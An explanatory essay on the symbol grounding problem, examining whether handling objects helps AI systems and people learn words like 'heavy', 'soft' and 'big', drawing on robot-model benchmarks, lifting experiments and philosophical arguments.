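# Embodiment and Interaction with Objects in Grounding Language

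## The problem of connecting words to things

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how words come to be about things in the world. The usual illustration is a learner who knows no Chinese and has only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more strings, never to a horse or a stone. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) distinguished two versions of the task. Someone learning Chinese as a second language might just manage it, as codebreakers sometimes do with ancient scripts, because they can match the patterns against a first language and a lifetime of experience. Someone learning Chinese as a first language could not, even with all of Chinese literature to study.

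People learn words such as "heavy", "soft" and "big" while lifting, squeezing and moving things, whereas most AI language systems learn them from text and pictures. Researchers in AI, psychology and philosophy disagree about whether handling objects gives a learner anything that descriptions, pictures or written measurements don't.

Harnad was concerned with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, based only on the symbols' shapes. The output has meaning only for the people who interpret it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) contrasts Harnad's argument, which he aimed only at such programs, with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, which Searle aimed at neural networks as well. In Searle's thought experiment, a man answers Chinese messages by following rules, without understanding any of them. Today's language models are neural networks, and philosophers still dispute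 how far Harnad's problem applies to them. Harnad also meant it as a problem for theories of the mind. An automated dictionary can do its job without any meanings of its own, though he suspected that robots and machine vision would work better with grounding.

Harnad proposed building words up from the senses. A horse casts many shapes on the eye, and the learner forms analogue copies of them, which Harnad called iconic representations. The learner can tell two horses apart by comparing these copies, but cannot recognise an animal as a horse this way, because the shapes of horses, mules and donkeys shade into one another. Recognition requires a categorical representation, a detector that keeps only the features separating horses from whatever they might be confused with. The learner usually acquires this detector from examples with feedback, and Harnad suggested neural networks as the learning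 mechanism. The name "horse" attaches to the detector's output. Once "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, the two words can be combined to define a new one. A person who has never seen a zebra, but has heard that it is a horse with stripes, could pick one out at first sight.

Action hardly figures in this account. In a footnote, Harnad set motor skills aside, assumed that his account of sensory grounding would extend to them, and added that grounding through movement would no doubt be as important. The zebra example works because stripes are visible, but weight often is not. A sealed, opaque carton looks the same full or empty, so a detector that receives only images of it cannot tell which it is. Mass and stiffness are hidden properties, meaning that an object's appearance does not determine them. *Embodied Language Learning* (Amin and Rayz, 2024), a survey of the field, lists weight,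 hardness and deformability among the attributes that a learner cannot fully grasp by perception alone, and gives the example of lifting an opaque container to find out what "empty" means. Affordances, the actions that an object makes possible for an agent with a given body, raise a similar difficulty. The same stool affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler.

### Grounding, embodiment and interaction

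Amin and Rayz define embodied language learning as language acquisition by an agent that perceives and acts in a physical or virtual world, and so grounds its words in what it perceives and does. This definition combines three things that can occur separately. Grounding is whatever connects a word or internal representation to the things, qualities or events it is about. Embodiment is having a body, real or simulated, through which an agent senses and acts. Interaction is acting on an environment and receiving the consequences, rather than only observing it.

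Some grounding can occur without the other two. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a model that learned which words go with which objects from 61 hours of video and sound, recorded by a camera on one child's head. The model had no body and moved nothing. (The child had a body and moved a great deal, and those movements decided what the camera saw, so the example is less pure than it looks.)

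The same review describes V-JEPA 2, a robot controller with no language model. It was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. It then picked up and placed objects in two laboratories with 65 to 80% success, depending on the object. The controller acts through a body and receives the consequences, but it has no words to connect to things. Its internal representations may still connect to the objects it moves, which is why the definition of grounding covers representations as well as words.

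Interaction without a body is also common. A software agent that edits a program, runs it and reads the error message has acted and received feedback. Embodiment without interaction is rarer, since a body that could never act would not meet the definition of embodiment, but it can occur temporarily, as when a robot stands still and watches a person lift a box.

### How the models learn

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next one slightly more probable. After a great many of these steps, the network represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects which words it occurs with and in what contexts. Trott remarks in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol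 grounding problem (pt. 1)* that this puts the model close to the dictionary learner's position.

A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images or video as input. An added component converts these into lists of numbers that the network can process alongside words, and the model is trained on pictures paired with text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further to output robot movements. The extra training data are recordings of robots at work, often with a person steering the arm remotely. Each recording contains camera images, the movements made and usually an instruction such as "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) describes two main designs. One produces movements piece by piece, the way a language model produces words. The other adds a second network that starts from random noise and refines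 it into a short sequence of movements.

Most VLAs learn by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of correct answers or actions. The algorithm compares the network's output with the person's movement and reduces the difference. Nobody carries out the network's own movement during this training, so the network learns nothing about what that movement would have caused. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a reward that depends on the result of the model's action, such as one point if the milk lands in the basket. Training then makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The reward measures how an attempt turned out but does not supply the right movement.

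The difference matters for any claim about learning through action. A VLA trained only on other people's demonstrations learned by observing, even though it has a body when it works. Even then, it can make many movements before it sees their effects. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) lists VLAs that by default make between 7 and 50 movements before observing the scene again. In the simulator used in the paper, which runs at 20 movements a second, 50 movements take two and a half seconds.

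### What a fair test holds constant

Suppose a robot lifts a few hundred sealed cartons, some full and some empty, while receiving the words "heavy" and "light", and afterwards uses those words better than a model that never lifted anything. The lifting may have helped, but so may the additional training, pictures or sentences containing "heavy", or a better network to begin with. In a fair test, the learners differ only in their source of experience. They all start from the same network, receive the same objects, words and amount of training, and are then tested on cartons and phrases that none of them has met.

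The weakest baseline is a model that has only text, including as many new sentences about cartons as the robot received. If the robot does better, this shows only that something outside language helped, which might be the camera rather than interaction with the cartons.

If the rival receives images or video of the same lifts, that explanation no longer holds. A gain over this rival points to information the camera did not capture, such as the load on the arm. A rival with video is harder to beat than one with images, because the lifter's movement can reveal hidden properties of the carton, such as its weight. Xu cites experiments in which people lift heavier objects later and more slowly.

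A third rival model receives the robot's measurements as text, such as the weight of carton 14 (309 grams) and the forces at the gripper at each moment. This comparison bears most directly on whether a body is needed, because a kitchen scale can also measure weight. If this model does as well as the one that learns from lifting, then lifting contributed only facts that could have come from another source. If the lifting model does better, the form of the signal helped, perhaps because the network learns more easily from a continuous force than from digits. But the text must include everything the sensors recorded, or the gain may come from the missing detail.

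The last rival is a passive control, a comparison learner that receives the images, forces and outcomes of lifts it did not choose. A gain for the active learner would show that choosing mattered, for instance because the learner could repeat a lift with a surprising result or test a guess about which carton was full. If both learners are neural networks that start out identical and train by the same rule on the same records in the same order, they will end up the same, apart from random variation, and the comparison can show nothing. The passive network therefore needs records that match the active learner's in kind and amount but come from lifts chosen by a script or another robot.

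These gains may differ in size from word to word. Lifting an object should help little with "red", so a test that averages over "red" and "heavy" could easily miss a real effect for "heavy".

### Why completing a task does not show that a word is grounded

Robot researchers mostly report how often a robot completes its task. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) uses the instruction "Pick up the red mug" to explain that a robot that succeeds may handle only word combinations it met in training, or may rely on an incidental cue. In the paper's small test, an agent in a simulated grid interpreted each single symbol accurately but failed on a combination withheld from training, even though combining its own interpretations by the stated rule would have given the right answer.

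Incidental cues are a practical problem in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a VLA that made nearly the same movement when random letters replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket. In another benchmark, the scene alone showed most of what the robot was supposed to do. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time on average across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with them.

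Words can steer a VLA's movement when nothing else in the scene identifies the task. When something else does, how much words affect the movement depends on the model's training. Xie and Alanwar kept the scene fixed and replaced the instruction with one for a different task. OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction in 97% of trials when one scene allowed ten different goals, but in only 0 to 1% when the arrangement of objects already identified the usual task. In scenes of the second kind, another model, π0.5, did the instructed task 28% of the time, the usual task 30% of the time, and neither 42% of the time.

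A model may respond to one part of a sentence and not to another. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that when π0.5 was given an instruction consisting of "do not" followed by a task, it still completed the task in 29 of 30 trials.

Xu ran the test closest to the word "heavy". In simulation, Xu raised a milk carton's mass from 31.7 to 308.9 grams without changing its appearance, and the instruction now called it a "full carton of milk". Across 13 such tasks, five of six VLAs commanded much the same lift as for the original object. The sixth, SmolVLA, lifted more slowly, but it did the same when the mass was unchanged and the instruction said "empty carton" or just "carton". Two of the five, π0.5 and VLA-JEPA, kept their success rates within five percentage points of the original, so their scores alone could have been mistaken for evidence that they had adjusted to the weight.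 The test is poor evidence, however, that robots cannot learn "full" by lifting, because LIBERO gives every object the same low density, and the models' training there had never tied the word to a heavier load.

Success rates are also an unreliable measure of skill. Ide and colleagues found two VLAs that both scored about 98% on one group of LIBERO tasks. When the target object was moved 4 to 12 centimetres, one scored 89.5% and the other 22.1%.

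The broadest check on such evidence is *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 105 papers on embodied agents that use language models, VLMs or VLAs. It examines what each paper's experiments establish about the role the paper assigns to language. One of its principles is that "Task success is not language attribution", because a better camera system, more robot data or a better controller can raise the score without changing how the agent handles language. The audit counted five kinds of evidence.

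| Evidence reported | Papers out of 105 |
|---|---|
| A traceable route from language to the component that uses it | 105 |
| A test that alters the language-derived content and reports the effect on behaviour | 97 |
| A check of that content against the scene, a sensor, a simulator or another physical reference | 76 |
| An observed outcome that changes a later decision or attempt | 30 |
| A matched comparison that separates language's contribution from the main rival explanation | 85 |

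The first row is complete because the audit included only papers with a traceable route. The 85 matched comparisons are more than the LIBERO results might suggest. Guo and colleagues do not offer the counts as estimates for the whole field, since they drew part of the sample from the most-cited papers and one author led the coding without an independent second coder. The audit examines what language contributes to action, rather than what action contributes to the meaning of a word. A paper could provide all five kinds of evidence without comparing its robot with a passive control or with a model that read the same measurements as text.

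## What handling an object reveals about its weight, softness and size

"Heavy", "soft" and "big" correspond to different physical quantities, so a written record would need different measurements for each word. A photograph leaves each quantity undetermined for a different reason.

*Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI systems that deal with the physical world, describes the general situation with two relations: sₜ₊₁ ~ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) and oₜ ~ p(oₜ | sₜ). Here s is the physical state of the world, including the mass of every object in it, a is the agent's action, and o is what the agent observes. The observation depends on the state but gives only a partial or noisy view of it. The full and empty cartons are different states that give the same observation until the agent lifts them.

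### The measurement behind each word

Gravity pulls an object of mass m downwards with a force of mg, where g is about 9.8 newtons per kilogram. Holding the object still takes an equal upward force, so an agent that measures this force can work out the mass. Half a litre of water in an opaque bottle has a mass of half a kilogram and adds about 4.9 newtons to the load. The agent also has to know how its hand is moving, because accelerating the bottle upwards at 2 metres per second squared raises the water's load from 4.9 to 5.9 newtons.

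For softness, the quantity is stiffness, k = ΔF/Δx, the extra force divided by the extra distance that the surface gives way. Suppose someone presses two identical-looking balls with 10 newtons each. One yields 2 millimetres, so its stiffness is 5 newtons per millimetre. The other yields 10 millimetres, so its stiffness is 1. Neither measurement is enough alone. A camera can record a dent of 10 millimetres, but a gentle push on a soft ball and a hard push on a stiff one can leave the same dent. A force sensor by itself would read 10 newtons for both balls. (Stiffness covers only one sense of "soft". Soft fur is mostly a matter of texture.)

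Size differs from weight and softness because a camera can measure it without touching the object. In a simple camera, an object of size S at distance Z makes an image of size fS/Z, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1000, an object 0.1 metres wide at 1 metre spans 100 pixels, and so does one 0.2 metres wide at 2 metres. If the camera moves 0.1 metres sideways, each object's image shifts by f times that movement divided by Z, which is 100 pixels for the near object and 50 for the far one. The object's distance can be calculated from this shift, and its size from the distance and the width of its image.

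This works only if the length of the step is known. A step of 0.2 metres would shift the far object by 100 pixels too, so a large scene with a large step can produce the same pictures as a small scene with a small step. An agent that measures its own movement knows this length, but someone watching the video may not. *Information Is Where You Find It* (Warren, 2021) describes bumblebees that seem to use this method. In front of a gap narrower than about two wingspans, a bee hovers and sweeps from side to side, about twice for the wider gaps and up to ten times for the narrowest. Warren proposes that the bee's tilt and the time since the sweep began determine its sideways speed, and that this speed, combined with the motion of the gap's edges across the eye, gives the gap's width.

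Besides movement, a viewer's eye height can also provide a measure of size. On level ground, the horizon crosses standing objects at the height of the viewer's eyes, so a post whose top just reaches the horizon is that tall. In one of Warren's experiments, experimenters secretly raised the floor beneath a gap, which made the gap wider by this measure, and people judged narrower gaps to be passable. In complete darkness, neither the floor nor the horizon is visible. Smeets, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *Size, weight, and expectations*, had people lift glowing balls in the dark at two distances and found that visual information about the balls' size was unreliable.

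Warren uses such cases to challenge the textbook view that an image is always too ambiguous to determine an object's size, rigidity or mass without prior knowledge. He argues that regularities in natural settings, such as objects resting on the ground, remove much of the ambiguity, though he does not claim they remove all of it. No such regularity helps with a sealed carton.

### What people do with their hands

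People use different hand movements to judge different properties of an object. In *Hand Movements*, Lederman and Klatzky (1987) gave 18 blindfolded adults an object to feel, then three more, and asked which of the three best matched the first in one named property, regardless of all others. A scorer then went through the videotapes of 11 participants frame by frame, looking for what Lederman and Klatzky call exploratory procedures, which are standard patterns of movement such as rubbing, pressing or hefting.

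| Property to match | Main movement | Average time spent on it | Longest average for any other property | Correct matches (chance is 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness | Pressing | 2.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 94% |
| Weight | Lifting clear of any support | 2.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 65% |
| Volume | Closing the hand around the object | 2.6 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 81% |

People pressed objects almost only to judge hardness and lifted them almost only to judge weight. They closed a hand around objects more generally, to judge temperature as well as size. These movements suit the physical properties being judged, because pressing produces both a force and a displacement, lifting puts the object's whole weight on the arm, and closing the hand lets a person compare the object's size with the hand's.

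Lederman and Klatzky ran a second experiment to test whether the movements people habitually use are also the most effective. On each trial, 48 students had to use one prescribed movement. Pressing was clearly the best way to judge hardness. For weight, lifting was not significantly more accurate than enclosing the object or following its contours, but it took 2 seconds, compared with 3 for enclosing and 11 for following contours. Following the contours was the only movement that proved necessary, and only for judging exact shape. People therefore tend to choose the best movement even where another would do. The result may understate how specialised the movements are, since it is hard to perform one without partly performing another.

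Both experiments compare ways of moving the hand, whereas Ernst Weber, in the nineteenth century, compared lifting with not moving. *The role of haptic versus visual volume cues in the size-weight illusion* recounts his finding that people distinguish weights more precisely when they lift them than when the weights are placed on a hand resting on a table. Lifting adds muscular effort to the pressure on the skin, so the improvement may come from the extra signal rather than from any choice of movement.

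### Steps and gaps measured by the body

For some affordances, researchers have measured how the limit depends on the body. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* describes a 1984 study in which Warren showed short and tall people steps of different heights and asked whether they could climb them. Tall people accepted higher steps, but both groups put the limit at about 0.88 of their leg length. Someone with legs 0.9 metres long would therefore accept a step of up to 0.79 metres, and someone with legs 0.8 metres long a step of up to 0.70 metres. A step of 0.75 metres is climbable only for the person with longer legs.

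Warren derived the limit from a simple model of the body, in which the highest possible step equals leg length plus upper leg length minus lower leg length. He and Suzanne Whang later found a similar constant for gaps. Both large and small people began to turn their shoulders when a gap was narrower than 1.3 times their shoulder width. When they only looked at the gap and judged whether they could walk straight through, they put the limit at 1.16 times their shoulder width.

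The participants in the stair study judged by eye, without climbing anything. They had years of climbing behind them, however, so the study does not show how the steps would look to someone who had never climbed. Practice does matter in a related case. Warren reports that people learn which gaps they can squeeze through by squeezing through gaps, which ties what they see to what their bodies can do. Yet the rule for stairs fits in one sentence, and a program with no legs could apply it to any pair of numbers. (Whether the program would then have the concept "climbable" is a separate dispute.)

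### Weight seen in another person's movement

Runeson and Frykholm (1981), in *Visual perception of lifted weight*, tested how well people can judge the weight of a box by watching someone lift it. They showed 26 observers videotapes of a person lifting and carrying a box, in which only 21 bright patches were visible. For each extra kilogram in the box, the observers' estimates rose by 0.87 kilograms on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8 kilograms. In a further experiment, estimates rose by 1.00 kilogram per kilogram for people watching a live lift and 1.20 for people doing the lifting, with standard deviations of 3.1 and 2.0 kilograms. Lifting gave more consistent estimates but exaggerated the differences between boxes.

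Before every five judgements, the observers saw a sample lift and heard its true weight. Bingham (1987), in *Kinematic Form and Scaling*, asked how much of their accuracy came from this. One labelled weight fixes only a single point on the scale, so observers must have relied at least partly on the movements to judge how much the weights differed, not just which was heavier. Bingham filmed people curling a barbell with one arm, their backs against a wall so that they could not lean to keep their balance. Observers were fairly accurate without a labelled example and more accurate with one. Lacking an example reduced their accuracy less when they judged effort, as a percentage of the lifter's maximum, than when they judged weight in pounds.

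The accuracy of weight judgments varies. In *Motor-Evoked Potentials in the Lower Back Are Modulated by Visual Perception*, observers of similar films reliably told three weights apart, but the slope of their estimates was only 0.47, so they greatly understated the differences. Bingham recounts that even when lifters tried to make a box look heavier or lighter than it was, observers could judge with fair accuracy both its real weight and the weight the lifter was pretending to lift.

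Valenti and Costall (1997), in *Visual Perception of Lifted Weight From Kinematic and Static (Photographic) Displays*, found that people could distinguish lifted weights well from still pictures of someone handling a box, especially pictures of slow, controlled actions such as walking with the box or setting it down. A model trained on ordinary photographs and video therefore receives some evidence about weight when they show people carrying things.

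Lifting experience may help viewers use this evidence. In *Sensorimotor expertise influences perceptual weight judgments during observation of a sport-specific gesture*, powerlifters watching someone else lift a barbell judged its weight more accurately than non-experts when it was 80 or 90% of the lifter's maximum. At 100% they had no advantage, probably because the lifter was visibly trembling. Powerlifters have presumably also watched many lifts, and their accuracy did not increase with their years of experience or their own strength, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of lifting.

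### Good guesses from appearance

People usually have some idea of what an everyday object, such as a cup or a brick, will weigh before they lift it. Larger things tend to be heavier. Bays (2024), in *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, analysed measurements of a large sample of liftable everyday objects and found a correlation of 0.67 between mass and volume, both on logarithmic scales. Volume alone thus accounts for about 45% of the variation in mass on that scale. The line through the data implies that an object with twice the volume typically has only about 1.4 times the mass, because larger objects tend to be less dense. Recognising the object or its material should narrow the guess further.

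A learner could use a catalogue to guess an object's weight, softness and size from its kind, but a particular object can differ from others of its kind. For example, a bottle gets lighter as someone drinks from it.

### Why felt heaviness is not mass

Lifting an object can also mislead people about its mass. Larger objects look heavier than smaller but otherwise identical ones, yet feel lighter when lifted, as Walker, Francis and Walker (2010) note in *The brightness-weight illusion*. In the size-weight illusion, when a person lifts two objects that weigh the same and seem to be made of the same material, the smaller one feels heavier. The illusion persists even when people know that the weights are equal, according to Pisu, Graf and Adams (2025) in *The size-weight illusion and beyond*.

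The size-weight illusion does not depend on sight or gravity. *The role of haptic versus visual volume cues in the size-weight illusion* reports that people blind from birth experience it as strongly as blindfolded sighted people do. In *Mass Is All That Matters in the Size–Weight Illusion*, the illusion was similarly strong when participants pushed objects instead of lifting them. Pushing an object reveals its mass through F = ma, without the person supporting its weight.

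To measure the size of the effect, Pisu and colleagues had thirty people lift pairs of black plastic cubes and estimate the weight of each cube. They had filled the cubes so that weight, size and density varied separately. Denser cubes felt heavier, and the effect of density was about three times as large when the two cubes weighed the same as when their weights were far apart. The equation the researchers fitted to their data predicts that if two cubes weigh the same but one is denser by 0.1 grams per cubic centimetre, the denser cube will feel about 37 grams heavier. When the weights differ by 200 grams, the same difference in density adds only about 13 grams. The illusion is therefore strongest between objects of exactly equal weight, which are the ones laboratories usually compare.

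Nobody has settled why the illusion happens. One explanation, set out in *New evidence for the sensorimotor mismatch theory of weight perception*, is that people expect the small object to be light and use too little force, and the resulting slow, difficult lift makes it feel heavy. The main objection is that after a few lifts people's fingers apply the right force to each object, yet the illusion remains. Bays proposes instead that the senses register common combinations of size and mass more precisely than rare ones. A small, heavy object is a rare combination, so the lifter's uncertainty about its weight extends further towards heavier values, which are rarer still, and this raises the estimate. Pisu and colleagues built a model on the same principle. It predicted the direction and size of people's errors well, but predicted poorly how much their estimates varied. People's estimates varied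 least when the two cubes had similar weights, whereas in the model the variation depended mainly on the cubes' relative sizes.

A model could learn the word "heavy" to mean either how much an object weighs or how heavy it feels. If two objects of different sizes each weigh 375 grams, a written record of their weights and a robot's force sensor would both support the answer "equally heavy", but people who lift them would say that the smaller one is heavier. An experimenter has to decide which answer counts as correct.

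### Heavy or big compared with what

Speakers call an object "heavy" or "big" by comparing it with a norm for its kind, so a measurement in kilograms or metres is not enough to tell whether the word applies. A heavy golf ball weighs far less than a light suitcase, and a big mouse is smaller than a small dog. In *Size Matters*, Buckingham and Goodale (2013) suggest that the norms behind felt heaviness change very slowly, so that one oddly weighted object does not reset what people expect of its kind. They cite a case in which golfers experienced a weight illusion with practice balls of the wrong weight. These norms need not match what people consciously believe. In Buckingham and Goodale's own experiment, people expected metal cubes to be denser than polystyrene ones, but when they lifted cubes of identical mass, their illusions did not follow those expectations.

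"Heavy" can also mean heavy for a particular person, which a scale doesn't measure. One of the lifters in Bingham's study could curl at most 20 pounds (about 9 kilograms) with one arm, so a barbell of that weight took all her strength. For someone who can curl 40 pounds, the same barbell is half the maximum.

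## Arguments for and against the need for bodily experience

People who say that a learner must handle objects to understand "heavy" may be making any of three claims, and an argument for one often gives little support to the others.

Those who argue that learners need bodily experience may mean that handling objects provides information that a learner's other sources lack and that the learner needs to use a word correctly. For example, lifting a sealed carton helps a learner judge whether to call it "heavy". A learner with only photographs would lack that information, but one with a kitchen scale would have it. Testing the claim therefore requires first listing the learner's other sources. A learner that used only those sources would refute the claim if it applied the word to new objects as well as a learner that had also handled objects. The claim cannot hold for every possible set of sources,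 because someone could in principle record whatever a person senses when lifting an object and pass it on to the learner.

The claim may instead be that handling objects makes learning faster or more general. A passive learner would then need more examples to reach the same result, or might cope less well with unfamiliar objects. This assumes that an active learner can choose the most informative trial, or that forces and movements are easier to learn from than sentences. A passive control that learned as fast and generalised as far as the active learner would refute the claim.

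Or they may mean that part of having the concept "heavy" is being able to perceive and act in certain ways, such as feeling a load and bracing for it. This assumes the abilities are part of the concept, not just the usual way of acquiring it. A perfect score on a written test would not refute the claim, because the test does not measure those abilities. A person who clearly had the concept but lacked the abilities would refute it, so the debate often turns to people with unusual bodies or senses.

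The claim about concepts does not specify how the abilities must arise. If an engineer copied a trained robot's network into a second, identical robot, the second robot could brace for loads without ever having lifted one. Some theorists would object that this robot has not yet interacted with the world itself. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) describes approaches that require symbols to be grounded in experience, meaning the history of an agent's own interactions with the world.

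### Arguments for bodily experience

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's theory of perceptual symbol systems, published in 1999, is a well-known basis for the claim about concepts. Barsalou holds that thinking about something partly re-enacts the perceptions and movements involved in dealing with it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* illustrates such theories with the word "football", which a person's mind would link to kicking movements, the look of a pitch and the sound of a ball being struck. The counterpart for "heavy" would be the strain of lifting. If Barsalou is right, people's concept of heaviness draws on their bodies. But his theory is about human minds, and concluding that nothing could have the concept in any other way requires a further premise.

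Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes the more sweeping argument that language can produce only concepts about grounding, never grounding itself, because any attempt to put an organism's wordless encounter with the world into words yields another description. But descriptions of every subject have this limit, and a description of digestion can be accurate and useful even though it isn't digestion. The argument shows that reading about loads is different from encountering one, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't establish whether a learner has to encounter one to mean something by "heavy".

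Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone, however much text it has. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. For example, the intent behind "Open the window!" is a wish about a particular window. A model trained only on text receives expressions without intents, so they argue that it cannot learn how the two pair up.

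In their story, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot observe the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict one islander's replies to the other. Then it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. Small talk goes well because it mostly serves a social purpose. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can only reply with a stock compliment, and she reads meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases her, and she grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help, since it could not pick out a stick from a row of objects.

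The story includes a prediction about behaviour that has held up poorly. Bender and Koller sent the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got back "You're not going to get away with this!" Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, cite a 2025 study in which language models passed the Turing test, where a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in a written conversation. Bender and Koller could reply that the test was not sensitive enough, or that these models had more than form to learn from, since developers train chatbots further on people's judgements of their answers. The second reply would limit their argument to models trained on form alone, which few people now use.

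Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that learning meaning requires a body. Bender and Koller allow communicative intents to be about bank accounts and computer files. In another of their thought experiments, a model learns from a vast collection of Java programs but has no compiler and no examples of what a program outputs for a given input. A file of such examples would supply some of the information the model lacks. The octopus could make similar progress with "heavy", without lifting anything, if a second cable carried the reading of a scale on the island whenever the islander called something heavy or light.

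In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) treat bodily experience as a separate source for learning language. They sort the possible sources into five "world scopes": curated collections of text, the text of the internet, perception, embodiment and social life. Each scope should let a learner answer questions that it could not answer from the earlier scopes alone. One of their questions is whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. Internet text may reveal that oranges and baseballs both roll, but not how much each one deforms. Video may show the deformation, but it is likely to mislead about the force required, because people treat baseballs much more roughly than oranges. An agent that handles all three objects can learn that the orange is like the baseball in texture and weight, and like the banana in having a peel and being edible.

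They also ask whether a ceramic plate or a paper plate would make the better frisbee. They argue that an agent with endless video would probably fail because it has never thrown anything and cannot test a new hypothesis by intervening. This shows that somebody has to get the evidence by throwing the plates, or at least know enough aerodynamics to predict the result, but the learner can read that person's report instead. Acting has a clearer advantage when a question is so new that no report exists.

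Bisk and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that people leave out of their writing whatever they assume everyone perceives. Text may therefore contain the least information about the most obvious facts. Researchers can measure how much is missing by testing text-trained models on questions about physical qualities.

Bisk and colleagues defend embodiment, but they introduce "heavy" and "soft" under perception, as words that get meaning from touch. They return to weight under embodiment, as a property that an agent can discover by acting. A learner might therefore need a sense of touch to understand these words without needing to choose its own movements.

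### Meaning without a body

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill defended language models with a theory of meaning as conceptual role, on which an internal state gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other states. Someone who has the concept "heavier" will conclude that if a trunk is heavier than a suitcase and the suitcase is heavier than a handbag, the trunk is heavier than the handbag. They will also expect the trunk to be harder to carry upstairs. A network could learn many such relations from text. If meaning consists only of these relations, lifting things is just one way to learn what "heavier" means.

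*The Vector Grounding Problem* objects that indefinitely many networks of relations are internally consistent, so something other than consistency must determine which one fits the actual world. Suppose someone swapped "heavy" with "light" in every text, then "hard" with "easy", "sink" with "float", and so on. After enough swaps, many of the relations would remain, but the words would be attached to the wrong properties.

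In practice, the relations seem to narrow the possibilities considerably. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews studies that matched words with images by comparing the similarities among the words with the similarities among the images. In one study, a simulated learner that already knew about 21 word-image pairs matched two new words with two new images correctly about 80% of the time. With 83 known pairs, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another study, a program that started with no known pairs sorted pictures into ten classes with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

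Those studies used images, so they do not show that the same method would find the right property for "heavy". Ramidi and Scharp also warn that the shared pattern may come from the algorithms, from human brains or from conditions on Earth. The last two sources would not prevent learning human words, which have the same origins.

Other philosophers argue that a word can refer to something because of the word's history, even if its user has never experienced the thing. Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that people can refer to Napoleon or to electrons without having perceived them, because their use of the word descends from earlier uses that did connect with the man or the particles. The words in a language model's training texts have the same kind of history, so the model's words might inherit their reference. Koch defends this claim about models only for proper names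 and a limited class of other terms, which may not include "heavy". Supporters of the need for bodily experience can also reply that people who read about electrons already know many other words from experience, as in Harnad's zebra example. Rhee accepts that reference can be passed on through language, but calls a model's reference derivative because it comes from what people do in the world.

#### The vector grounding problem

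The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how a language model's lists of numbers, or vectors, could be about anything. They call this the vector grounding problem, and begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding:

- Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing it is about.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with representations of sensing and moving, as in Barsalou's theory.
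- Relational grounding connects words with other words.
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to reach a shared understanding.
- Epistemic grounding connects words with stored facts, such as the entries in a database.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Linking "heavy" to a representation of muscular strain connects one representation to another, but doesn't explain what connects the strain to actual weight. An early version of their paper describes an imaginary implant that records everything its wearer perceives and does. Millions of people wear one from birth, and a network is trained to predict how the recordings continue. The network would associate "heavy" with the strain of lifting in great detail, but it would be predicting recordings of other people's lives, much as a language model predicts their text.

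Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about the thing, possibly through a long chain of causes. It must also have a history of selection, in which evolution, learning or training favoured the state because it carried that information. Text can satisfy the first condition because its writers live among the things they describe. For the second, they rely mainly on the further training in which developers reward a chatbot's accurate answers. The accuracy of an answer, such as that a full carton is heavier than an empty one, depends on the objects described, not on patterns in text.

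More tentatively, they argue that predicting text can be enough in narrow domains. Their example is a network trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

On this account a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and separate controllers carry them out. Nobody trains the language model on how the movements turn out, so its words are no better grounded than they were before it had a robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière judge VLAs differently, because their training favours internal states that help to produce successful movements. A theory that denies the need for a body therefore still allows training on robot actions to strengthen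 a model's connection to the world. (In VLAs that only copy demonstrations, success enters the training only through the choice of demonstrations.)

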